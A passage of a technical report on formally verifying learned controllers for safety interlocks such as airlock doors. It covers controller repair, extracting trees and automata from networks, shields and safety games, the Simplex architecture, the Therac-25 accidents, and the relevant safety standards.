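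Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method called ReachECO that searches for such decisions automatically. It relies on the fact that a DWC's thresholds divide the possible states into a finite number of rectangular cells. The controller gives the same command throughout a cell, so a reachability tool does not have to estimate a range of commands. ReachECO works roughly as follows:

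1. It starts with boxes that cover all the starting states, and computes boxes that contain every state the plant could reach in the next step. It splits them at the cell boundaries.
2. If a box can lead to an unsafe or losing state, it tries other commands there. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the plant safe for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds one or reaches the start.
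3. It records the safe alternatives. A constraint solver then chooses one command per cell so that all the repairs work together, and prefers commands close to the original ones. If two repairs conflict, the search goes further back.
4. It resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect.

The procedure ends successfully when it has checked a chosen number of steps, or when the next set of reachable states lies inside the current one. The second result proves safety for all time. If no repair works even at the start, ReachECO returns "unknown".

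In the door example, the repair would find no safe order at step 2, go back to step 1 and replace "open A" with "open neither". The change would apply only to the cell in which both sensors read "closed", the previous order was to open B, and someone requests A. The controller must have the previous order as an input, or the repair could not distinguish this case from one in which opening A is safe.

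The repair is a small additional circuit that detects the affected cells from their threshold bits, looks up a correction and adds it to the controller's output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the original behaviour is unchanged.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues prove three theorems about the method. The first is that ReachECO is sound, meaning that if it returns a controller, no run from the starting states reaches an unsafe state during the certified period. This requires that the plant model be correct and that the boxes never omit a reachable state.

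The second theorem is that the procedure always ends if the numbers of cells, commands, starting boxes and steps are finite and the constraint solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. In practice, the solver may run out of time.

The third guarantee is a limited form of completeness. ReachECO finds a safe controller if it tries every possible command and some controller with the same cells would pass the check, given the check's overestimates of the plant's movement and the losing states found so far. Trying every command is usually too slow, so the experiments used shorter lists, and the guarantee covers only controllers whose commands appear in those lists. An answer of "unknown" therefore does not prove that a safe controller is impossible.

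The theorems describe the algorithm, and an error in the program that implements it could still produce a false certificate.

### Three simulated benchmarks

The experiments covered a car following another, a spacecraft docking under a speed limit, and a car steering past two obstacles.

| | Following a car | Docking | Avoiding obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the state | 2 | 4 | 4 |
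| Controllers certified | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Unsafe test runs before repair | 12 to 33% | 0, 0 and 24% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Extent of the change | 8 or 13% of states | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 39 cells |
| Time for checking and repair | 2 or 19 s | 15, 23 and 65 min | 42 s |
| Period covered | all time | until docked | until the goal, or 100 steps |

In the car-following task, repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because collisions carried a large penalty. The two values for time and for the extent of the change depend on what the engineer supplied. The faster repair used a known formula for the distance at which braking can still prevent a crash. The slower one had to find the losing states itself, but considered only full braking as an alternative. With a wider choice of commands and no formula, the search was infeasible on the full task because it had to look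 11 or more steps ahead. Repair therefore still relied heavily on an engineer's knowledge of the plant.

With the same formula, retraining combined with the network verifier that implements VerSAILLE took an average of 1,760 seconds to produce certified ReLU controllers, while ReachECO took 2 seconds. The comparison favours circuits, but it involves different controllers and only one simple task.

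The docking result is the most impressive. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues report that no tool in the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition certified the full set of starting states, and their own analysis started from a larger set. It ran for more than 850 steps, until every remaining set of states had reached the docking zone. One controller needed no repair. The worst needed changes in fewer than one in 100,000 cells, but the patch for those changes took about 6,400 lookup tables, roughly three times as many as the controller's own two layers.

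In the obstacle task, the original car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. The violation could be a rare real fault or a false alarm caused by overestimating where the car could go. Either way, changing the 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof.

All three plants are simulated and have few state variables. The calculations that bound their motion were written separately for each benchmark. An airlock also has few state variables, but someone would have to derive similar bounds for its doors and sensors.

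### Extracting a tree or an automaton

Another approach is to train an ordinary network and then extract a simpler controller from it, such as a decision tree or a finite automaton. A decision tree applies a series of tests, for example whether request a is larger than request b, and ends in a command. A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) applies the same idea to logic networks.

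An engineer can check a small tree by examining every path through it. If each path ends in "open A", "open B" or "open neither", the tree has the command property. But this proves nothing about the network the tree came from.

The faulty two-door network from the start of the report opens both doors when the requests are nearly equal. A tree extracted from it might be "open A if a is larger than b, otherwise open B". This tree never opens both doors, and it agrees with the network on all inputs except the nearly equal requests. Installing the tree would avoid this fault, but installing the network because the tree passed the check would leave the fault in place.

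To transfer the proof to the network, an engineer has to show that the extracted controller and the network always give the same commands. For a network without memory, this means checking, for each path of the tree, whether any input that follows the path can make the network give a different command. These checks are ordinary network queries, and an engineer who can answer all of them could usually have proved the interlock property directly. Extraction therefore mostly makes sense if the extracted controller replaces the network.

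An automaton extracted from a network with memory may be more useful, because its states can suggest an invariant. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains networks to do arithmetic and simulate other programs by reading and writing symbols on a grid. One of its extraction methods records the network's hidden states during sample runs and groups nearby ones. Each group becomes a state of the automaton. If the groups imply contradictory transitions, the method starts again with a smaller distance threshold. Transitions that never occur in the samples remain undefined.

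Another method uses networks whose hidden state consists of probabilities. Further training pushes each transition probability close to 0 or 1, and the resulting automaton keeps only the most likely transition.

Papazov and colleagues obtained eight proofs that the extracted automata perform their tasks correctly on inputs of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and separate programs checked the finite lists of transitions.

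The proofs apply to the networks only under further assumptions. The first method requires that no future run contradict the extracted automaton. In one test, the automaton stopped changing after 23 sample runs, which supports this assumption but does not prove it. The second method requires the hidden state to always stay within a distance ε of the automaton's exact state. If rounding changes each score by at most ρ, the correct action's score must also exceed every other action's score by more than ε + 2ρ. This requirement resembles the margin in the previous section, but nobody has proved the bound on ε for every run.

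Papazov and colleagues also show why matching the training examples is not enough. They constructed automata that reproduce every correct run of binary addition and multiplication within the training lengths but stop too early on longer inputs. An airlock controller with the same defect might work for every sequence its engineers tried but fail on an unusually long one.

### The cost, and use in real interlocks

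On the robot tasks, using a circuit reduced the reward by anywhere from nothing to about a third. Circuits also take longer to train than ordinary networks. On four of the robots, DWCs of the standard size or smaller took up to three times as long. On Humanoid, which has 376 sensor values, the largest circuit in the timing test took 7.7 times as long. Kresse and Lampert write that training is currently feasible only in simulation, so a controller could not keep learning on the machine it controls.

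There is less evidence for decision trees. Kresse and Lampert report that an earlier method of extracting trees for robot control worked at least on HalfCheetah. They consider it unclear whether trees trained directly, without a network to imitate, can handle tasks with many inputs.

None of these studies reports using a learned circuit, a repaired controller or an extracted automaton in a real interlock. The circuits sorted records or controlled simulated machines, and the automata manipulated symbols. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) concerns a real access interlock at CERN, but its PLCs run conventional programs. A PLC in each of 16 zones monitors the doors and emergency handles and can stop the particle beam, and a separate central PLC decides when people may enter.

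## Proving a small guard instead of the learned controller

Even after a repair, the proof has to cover the whole learned circuit. An engineer can leave the learned controller out of the proof by placing a guard, a small program of written rules, between the controller and the doors. The controller can only request movements, and the guard orders only the movements its rules allow. The proof covers the guard and has to hold whatever the controller requests.

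### The network as an arbitrary input

The two-rung ladder program from the section on PLCs can serve as this guard if its requests, here wantA and wantB, come from the network instead of from buttons:

```
rung 1:  outA := wantA and closedB and not outB
rung 2:  outB := wantB and closedA and not outA
```

The earlier proof of the command property applies unchanged, because it allows any values for the requests and does not include the network. The network's size, memory and order of internal steps therefore do not affect the proof, and retraining the network does not require a new one. Rounding does not matter either, because the guard reads only a yes or a no for each door. If the network is a slow language model, the guard still runs in every scan and treats a missing answer as no request.

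The door property follows from the door model and three cases used in the door proof, with the guard's orders replacing the network's.

If the sensors are one scan late, the guard stops A from opening right after B, but it doesn't stop B from opening right after A. Rung 1 reads outB before rung 2 updates it, so it checks the order B received in the previous scan. Rung 2 checks only A's new order. Suppose the network requests A and then, one scan later, B instead. A is already opening, but its sensor still reads "closed" and outA is now false, so the guard opens B as well. Storing A's previous order as prevA and adding the contact "not prevA" to rung 2 fixes this.

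Research papers usually call such a guard a shield, as in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) treats the controller as a black box. Its shield passes the controller's output through as long as the safety rule holds, and otherwise computes a correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a shield can act before the controller and give it a list of safe actions, or act after it and replace an unsafe choice.

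### Computing the guard as a game

An algorithm can also work out the guard's rules from a model of the doors. One example uses the doors from the previous section whose motors start one step after an order, even if the controller has withdrawn it by then. The state records which doors are open and which order, if any, the guard gave in the previous step, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 states. An open door without an order may or may not finish closing during a step.

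The algorithm treats this as a game. At each step the guard chooses "open A", "open B" or "open neither", and the doors then make any movement the model allows. The guard loses if both doors are ever open at once.

1. Nine of the 12 states have at most one door open. The algorithm starts with these.
2. It removes the state in which A is open and the previous order was to open B. B will now open whatever the guard does, and A may still be open. The mirror-image state goes too, which leaves seven.
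3. It checks the seven again. In each of them, "open neither" is certain to keep the system among the seven, so nothing more has to go.

The guard then permits every action that cannot lead out of the remaining states:

| Doors | Previous order | Permitted now |
|---|---|---|
| both closed | none | open A, open B, open neither |
| both closed | open A | open A, open neither |
| both closed | open B | open B, open neither |
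| only A open | open A or none | open A, open neither |
| only B open | open B or none | open B, open neither |

A door may open only if the other door is closed and received no order in the previous step. The repair for late sensors uses the same rule.

In general, let W₀ be the set of safe states. Each round computes

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action whose possible results all lie in Wₖ

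The calculation stops when a round removes nothing, which always happens eventually if there are finitely many states. The final set W is called the winning region. If the system starts in W and the guard permits only actions whose possible results all lie in W, then W is an invariant and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

The repeated removal matters because a violation may become unavoidable long before it happens. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down well before the edge. The airlock needs only one round of removal because its motors respond only one step late.

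No guard can safely permit more actions than this one, because any other action could take the system out of W, and from there the doors could force a violation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves the corresponding theorem for shields that restrict the controller's choices in advance. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls such a guard the most permissive shield, and notes that a shield keeps the controller safe both during and after learning.

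Solving a safety game takes little computation for its size. According to *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), the time needed grows with the number of states plus the number of transitions between them. The game can also leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. A network that schedules an airlock may use data on queues, energy prices and the weather, but the game still has 12 states.

### Supervisors and Simplex

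Control engineers have studied the same construction since the 1980s under the name supervisory control. Its models divide events into those a supervisor can prevent, such as an order to open, and those it cannot, such as a person pressing a button or a door drifting off its stop. A state is lost if an event the supervisor cannot prevent can lead from it to a violation. Supervisory control usually also requires that the system can always complete its task, for example that a person in the chamber can still get out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) lists supervisory control alongside shields as a technique designed for absolute guarantees.

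Lui Sha explained the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's, shows the architecture's parts: a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple and reliable fallback, and logic that checks safety and switches between them.

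Sorting a list is a small example. A fast but unproved program sorts the list, a proved program checks the result, and a slow, proved sorting program takes over if the check fails. The final list is correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

A list can safely be checked after it is produced, but checking a door after it has opened is too late to keep it shut. A Simplex controller for a machine therefore has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. The states in which the fallback can do so form a set much like the winning region, though it may be smaller because it depends on one particular fallback and not on the best possible choice in each state. In practice, a shield typically corrects a single action, while Simplex hands control to a complete second controller. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown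 Dynamics*, treat shielding and Simplex as one design.

### What the guarantee needs

A proof about the guard protects the doors only under these conditions:

- The guard writes the door outputs last, and nothing else can write them. A maintenance rung after the guard, such as "outB := outB or manualB", would invalidate the proof. The network must also be unable to change the guard's memory or its sensor inputs.
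- The sensors are correct and no later than the model allows. The strong magnet at Duane Arnold would have defeated this guard too.
- The guard has a safe fallback in every state it can reach. For these doors, it is "open neither". A moving train has no such easy option, so its guard has to start braking while there is still enough track.
- The guard runs in every scan, even if the network has crashed, and the system starts in the winning region.
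- The door model includes every movement that the real doors can make.

A guard for an unmanned ground vehicle did not meet the last condition. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues wanted a network to steer the vehicle to a given point with a given heading and speed. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state has a safe action unless the vehicle has already arrived. Together these facts serve the same purpose as the winning region, but for a system with continuous movement. The proof took several person-months.

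ModelPlex, the tool that derived the query for VerSAILLE, then produced a guard from the proof. The guard worked in a simulation with a simple vehicle model. Kopylov and colleagues could not use it on the real vehicle because the proof assumed that the steering responds instantly, and the real steering does not. They retrained the network on a more accurate model, and testers liked its driving, but that version had no proved guard.

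The proof also assumes that the controller can react at any moment. It shows that each safe state has an action that stays safe for some positive time, but that time could be shorter than a real controller's cycle. An engineer who wants a guard for a PLC has to prove that each safe state has an action that stays safe for at least one full scan.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It treated patients either with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was never supposed to fire with the target out of the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the designers of the Therac-25 relied mainly on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to at least six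 people, several of whom died.

In one fault, the software could miss a change of treatment mode if the operator edited the screen within about eight seconds. In another, the program checked the position of the equipment in the beam's path only when a certain variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte and the program added 1 to it on every pass, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check. The Therac-20's software also had a fault like the first, but its hardware blew a fuse and no patient received an overdose.

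The Therac-25 accidents do not rule out a software guard, such as one on a PLC. The Therac-25's safety checks shared variables and timing with the code for the operator's screen, and no independent device backed them up. Separating the guard from the rest of the software removes the first weakness. To catch the rollover, a proof would also have had to model the variable as a byte. A proof that assumed integers of unlimited size would have missed it, as would a bounded search of a few dozen passes.

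### Progress and the cost of interference

A guard that always outputs "open neither" satisfies every safety property in this section, but it prevents anyone from passing through the airlock. Choosing the most permissive guard avoids needless refusals, but doesn't ensure that the network requests the right door. If the network always requests A, the two-rung guard never opens B.

To prove progress for an arbitrary network, the guard has to override the network's commands as well as block them. It could, for example, count how long someone has waited at B and, after 600 scans, ignore the network, wait for A to close, and open B. If A always closes within 100 scans of its last order, the guard orders B to open within little more than 700 scans, or about 70 seconds at 100 milliseconds each. The proof needs that assumption about A, which fails if someone props the door open. When people are waiting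 at both doors, the guard also has to alternate between them.

An algorithm can also compute such a guard, but it has to solve a harder game. A goal that must recur forever, such as serving each door, produces a Büchi game. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* gives the solving time as the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions. For a million states and ten million transitions, the safety game takes on the order of 11 million steps, while the Büchi game may take ten trillion.

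Frequent refusals can also make the controller worse. Suppose the network requests B during training, the guard orders neither door to open, and the training program records the result as the effect of requesting B. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that such corrections can bias learning. If the guard instead removes unsafe actions before the network chooses, the record is accurate, but the training algorithm has to support such restrictions. A network trained without a guard may also reach unfamiliar states once a guard starts refusing its requests.

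### A guard that learns how well the brakes work

A guard has to be safe even if every unknown takes its worst value, which can make it very restrictive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents guards that become more permissive as measurements arrive.

Their basic example is a train that must stop before position e. It is at position x with speed v, it can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller decides at least once every T seconds. The guard permits acceleration only if

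x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The terms after x are the distance the train covers while accelerating and the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 and T one second, the train needs 241 metres of free track. If the guaranteed braking rate is only 0.5, the train needs about 462 metres. If measurements then show that the rate is at least 0.8, the requirement falls to about 296 metres.

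An engineer proves the rule once, for all possible values of such a limit. While the train runs, the guard calculates the limit from noisy measurements. The proof holds only if tightening the limit never makes a safe state unsafe.

Feng and colleagues tested their guards on four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. The table compares the average reward without a guard, with an adaptive guard, and with the same guard when it cannot learn from measurements. The last two columns give the average number of crashes without a guard.

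| Task | No guard | Adaptive | Not adaptive | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 | 1.3 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 | 0 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 | 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 | 0.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 | 25 |

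Neither kind of guard allowed any crashes. The adaptive guard reduced the reward by at most 16 per cent, while the non-adaptive guard reduced it by about a third or more. In the bridge task, the robot learned nothing useful without the measurements. Guarding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time during training. Of the 32 statements that needed a proof, 27 were proved automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

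Because the measurements are noisy, a limit calculated from them can be wrong, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. In most of the tests, the allowed chance of an unsafe run was one in ten million per episode. These chances add up, so if every airlock cycle counted as an episode, the bound on the chance of at least one unsafe run in a million cycles would be 10 per cent. An interlock should therefore use fixed worst-case limits wherever it can, and airlock doors are slow enough that doing so has little downside.

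### Guards that tolerate some risk

Pranger and Könighofer's contribution is mainly practical. Their earlier tool, Tempest, computes guards for systems with random behaviour, but users had to load its output tables into their training programs themselves. Their new library, TempestPy, does this automatically in Python, the language most such programs use.

For each action in each state, Tempest calculates the risk, which is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The guard permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

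In one test, the controller had to cross a slippery grid next to lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping north or south on each slippery tile. With guard thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, it earned high rewards early in training but had a small number of accidents. Without a guard, it earned reasonable rewards but had accidents throughout training. In another test, a patrolling opponent tried to catch the controller. With a guard that assumed the worst about the opponent and tolerated no risk, the controller learned to reach its goal and avoid the opponent. Tempest lists every state, so it handles only small models, but an airlock's model is small.

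A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. A controller allowed a 1 per cent risk of an accident at every step could take that risk 100 times, which would give it a 63 per cent chance of an accident. Heck and colleagues make the same criticism of standard probabilistic shields. They also prove that when the rule tolerates some risk, no guard can both keep the total risk within the limit and never interfere with a safe controller.

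Their example can be told as a coin toss. Heads leads to one room and tails to another, and each room has a safe and a fatal option. The permitted risk is 50 per cent, so a controller that chooses the fatal option only after heads, or only after tails, is within the limit. A guard that never overrides either of these controllers must permit the fatal option in both rooms, so it also permits a controller that always chooses it. The guard's decision depends only on the current room, not on what the controller would have done in the other.

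An interlock avoids this problem because its permitted risk is zero. If two guards never allow a violation in the model, a guard that permits whatever either one permits is also safe, so the airlock game has a single best answer.

### A guard for a system with unknown behaviour

Reed and Lahijanian build their guard's model from data, whereas these other guards all start from a model that somebody wrote. They fit a statistical model that predicts the next state, with a bound on its error. They then divide the states into cells and calculate upper and lower limits on the probability of each move between cells. The guard assumes the worst-case probabilities within these limits.

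Their largest test used a simulated observation satellite with 35 operating modes. It had to keep enough power and stop the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, from spinning too fast. They collected 125,000 data points for each mode and divided the states into 51,450 cells. Building the model took 17 hours, and computing the guard took under five minutes. They then gave 1,000 simulated satellites random commands for ten orbits. All the satellites with the guard survived, and the rest failed.

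The proof covers much less than the test. It shows, for about 60 per cent of the cells, that the chance of a violation in the next two one-minute steps is below 5 per cent. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere. They suspect that the six numbers they used to describe the satellite leave out too much. For example, the wheel speeds did not include the direction of rotation.

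An airlock guard has to work for all time, so a method like this cannot yet replace a door model written by an engineer. Data can still help check that model. If a closed door ever moves without an order, the model is wrong, and the guard can stop all movement and raise an alarm.

### What standards and law say about a network as the safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry. Both grade a safety function by how reliable it has to be, from safety integrity level 1 to level 4. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it from level 2 upwards. IEC 61511 does not consider neural networks for this role, which leaves an engineer without an accepted way to justify one, although the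 standard does not explicitly ban them.

A guard fits these standards much better. IEC 61511 treats the ordinary control system and the safety system as separate layers. The network can belong to the control system, and the guard, a conventional program, to the safety system.

Fink and colleagues name three newer documents that do address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for cars, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also describe how to get from a hazard to a proof. A safety engineer defines the requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a specialist in formal methods translates those into a property that a tool can check. TR 5469 distinguishes a learned model inside a safety function from one outside it that could still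 interfere. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to set some.

European law does not forbid a learned safety function, but the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, as adopted in 2023, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers a network whose weights are fixed after training. If a conventional guard performs the safety function and the network only makes requests, the network probably falls outside this category, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the network cannot interfere with the guard.

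In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published similar guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to maintain human oversight and build in fail-safe mechanisms.

### Why verify the network as well

The airlock guard prevents only one hazard. It does not stop the network from withdrawing an order while someone stands in the doorway, cycling a door until its motor overheats, or leaving a person in the chamber during a fire. The game did not include these events, so the winning region does not account for them. The controller generated for the Princess Marijke complex had the same weakness when its requirements lacked a rule for emergencies.

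Verifying the network does not automatically solve this, because a verifier also checks only the properties someone has written down. If the guard has the sensor it needs, adding the missing rule to the guard is usually better than proving that the network satisfies it. A doorway sensor and one more contact can keep a door open while someone stands there, whatever command the network sends. The guard's proof then has to cover the old and new rules together, since both may apply at once.

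Network verification is more useful for properties the guard cannot enforce well. One is that the network eventually serves every request, so the guard rarely has to overrule it. Another is that the network never requests a movement the guard would refuse. For a feedforward network with sensors that are never late, checking the second property means running the three queries from the door proof. If the property holds, the guard never intervenes and cannot degrade the controller's performance. Otherwise, the counterexamples show which situations to add to the training data.

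Pranger and Könighofer mention a method that uses network verification to find the regions where a controller may be unsafe and switches the shield on only there. This can save time when a shield takes a lot of computation to run. For an airlock, it would save only a few contacts, and the doors' safety would again depend on a correct proof about the network.
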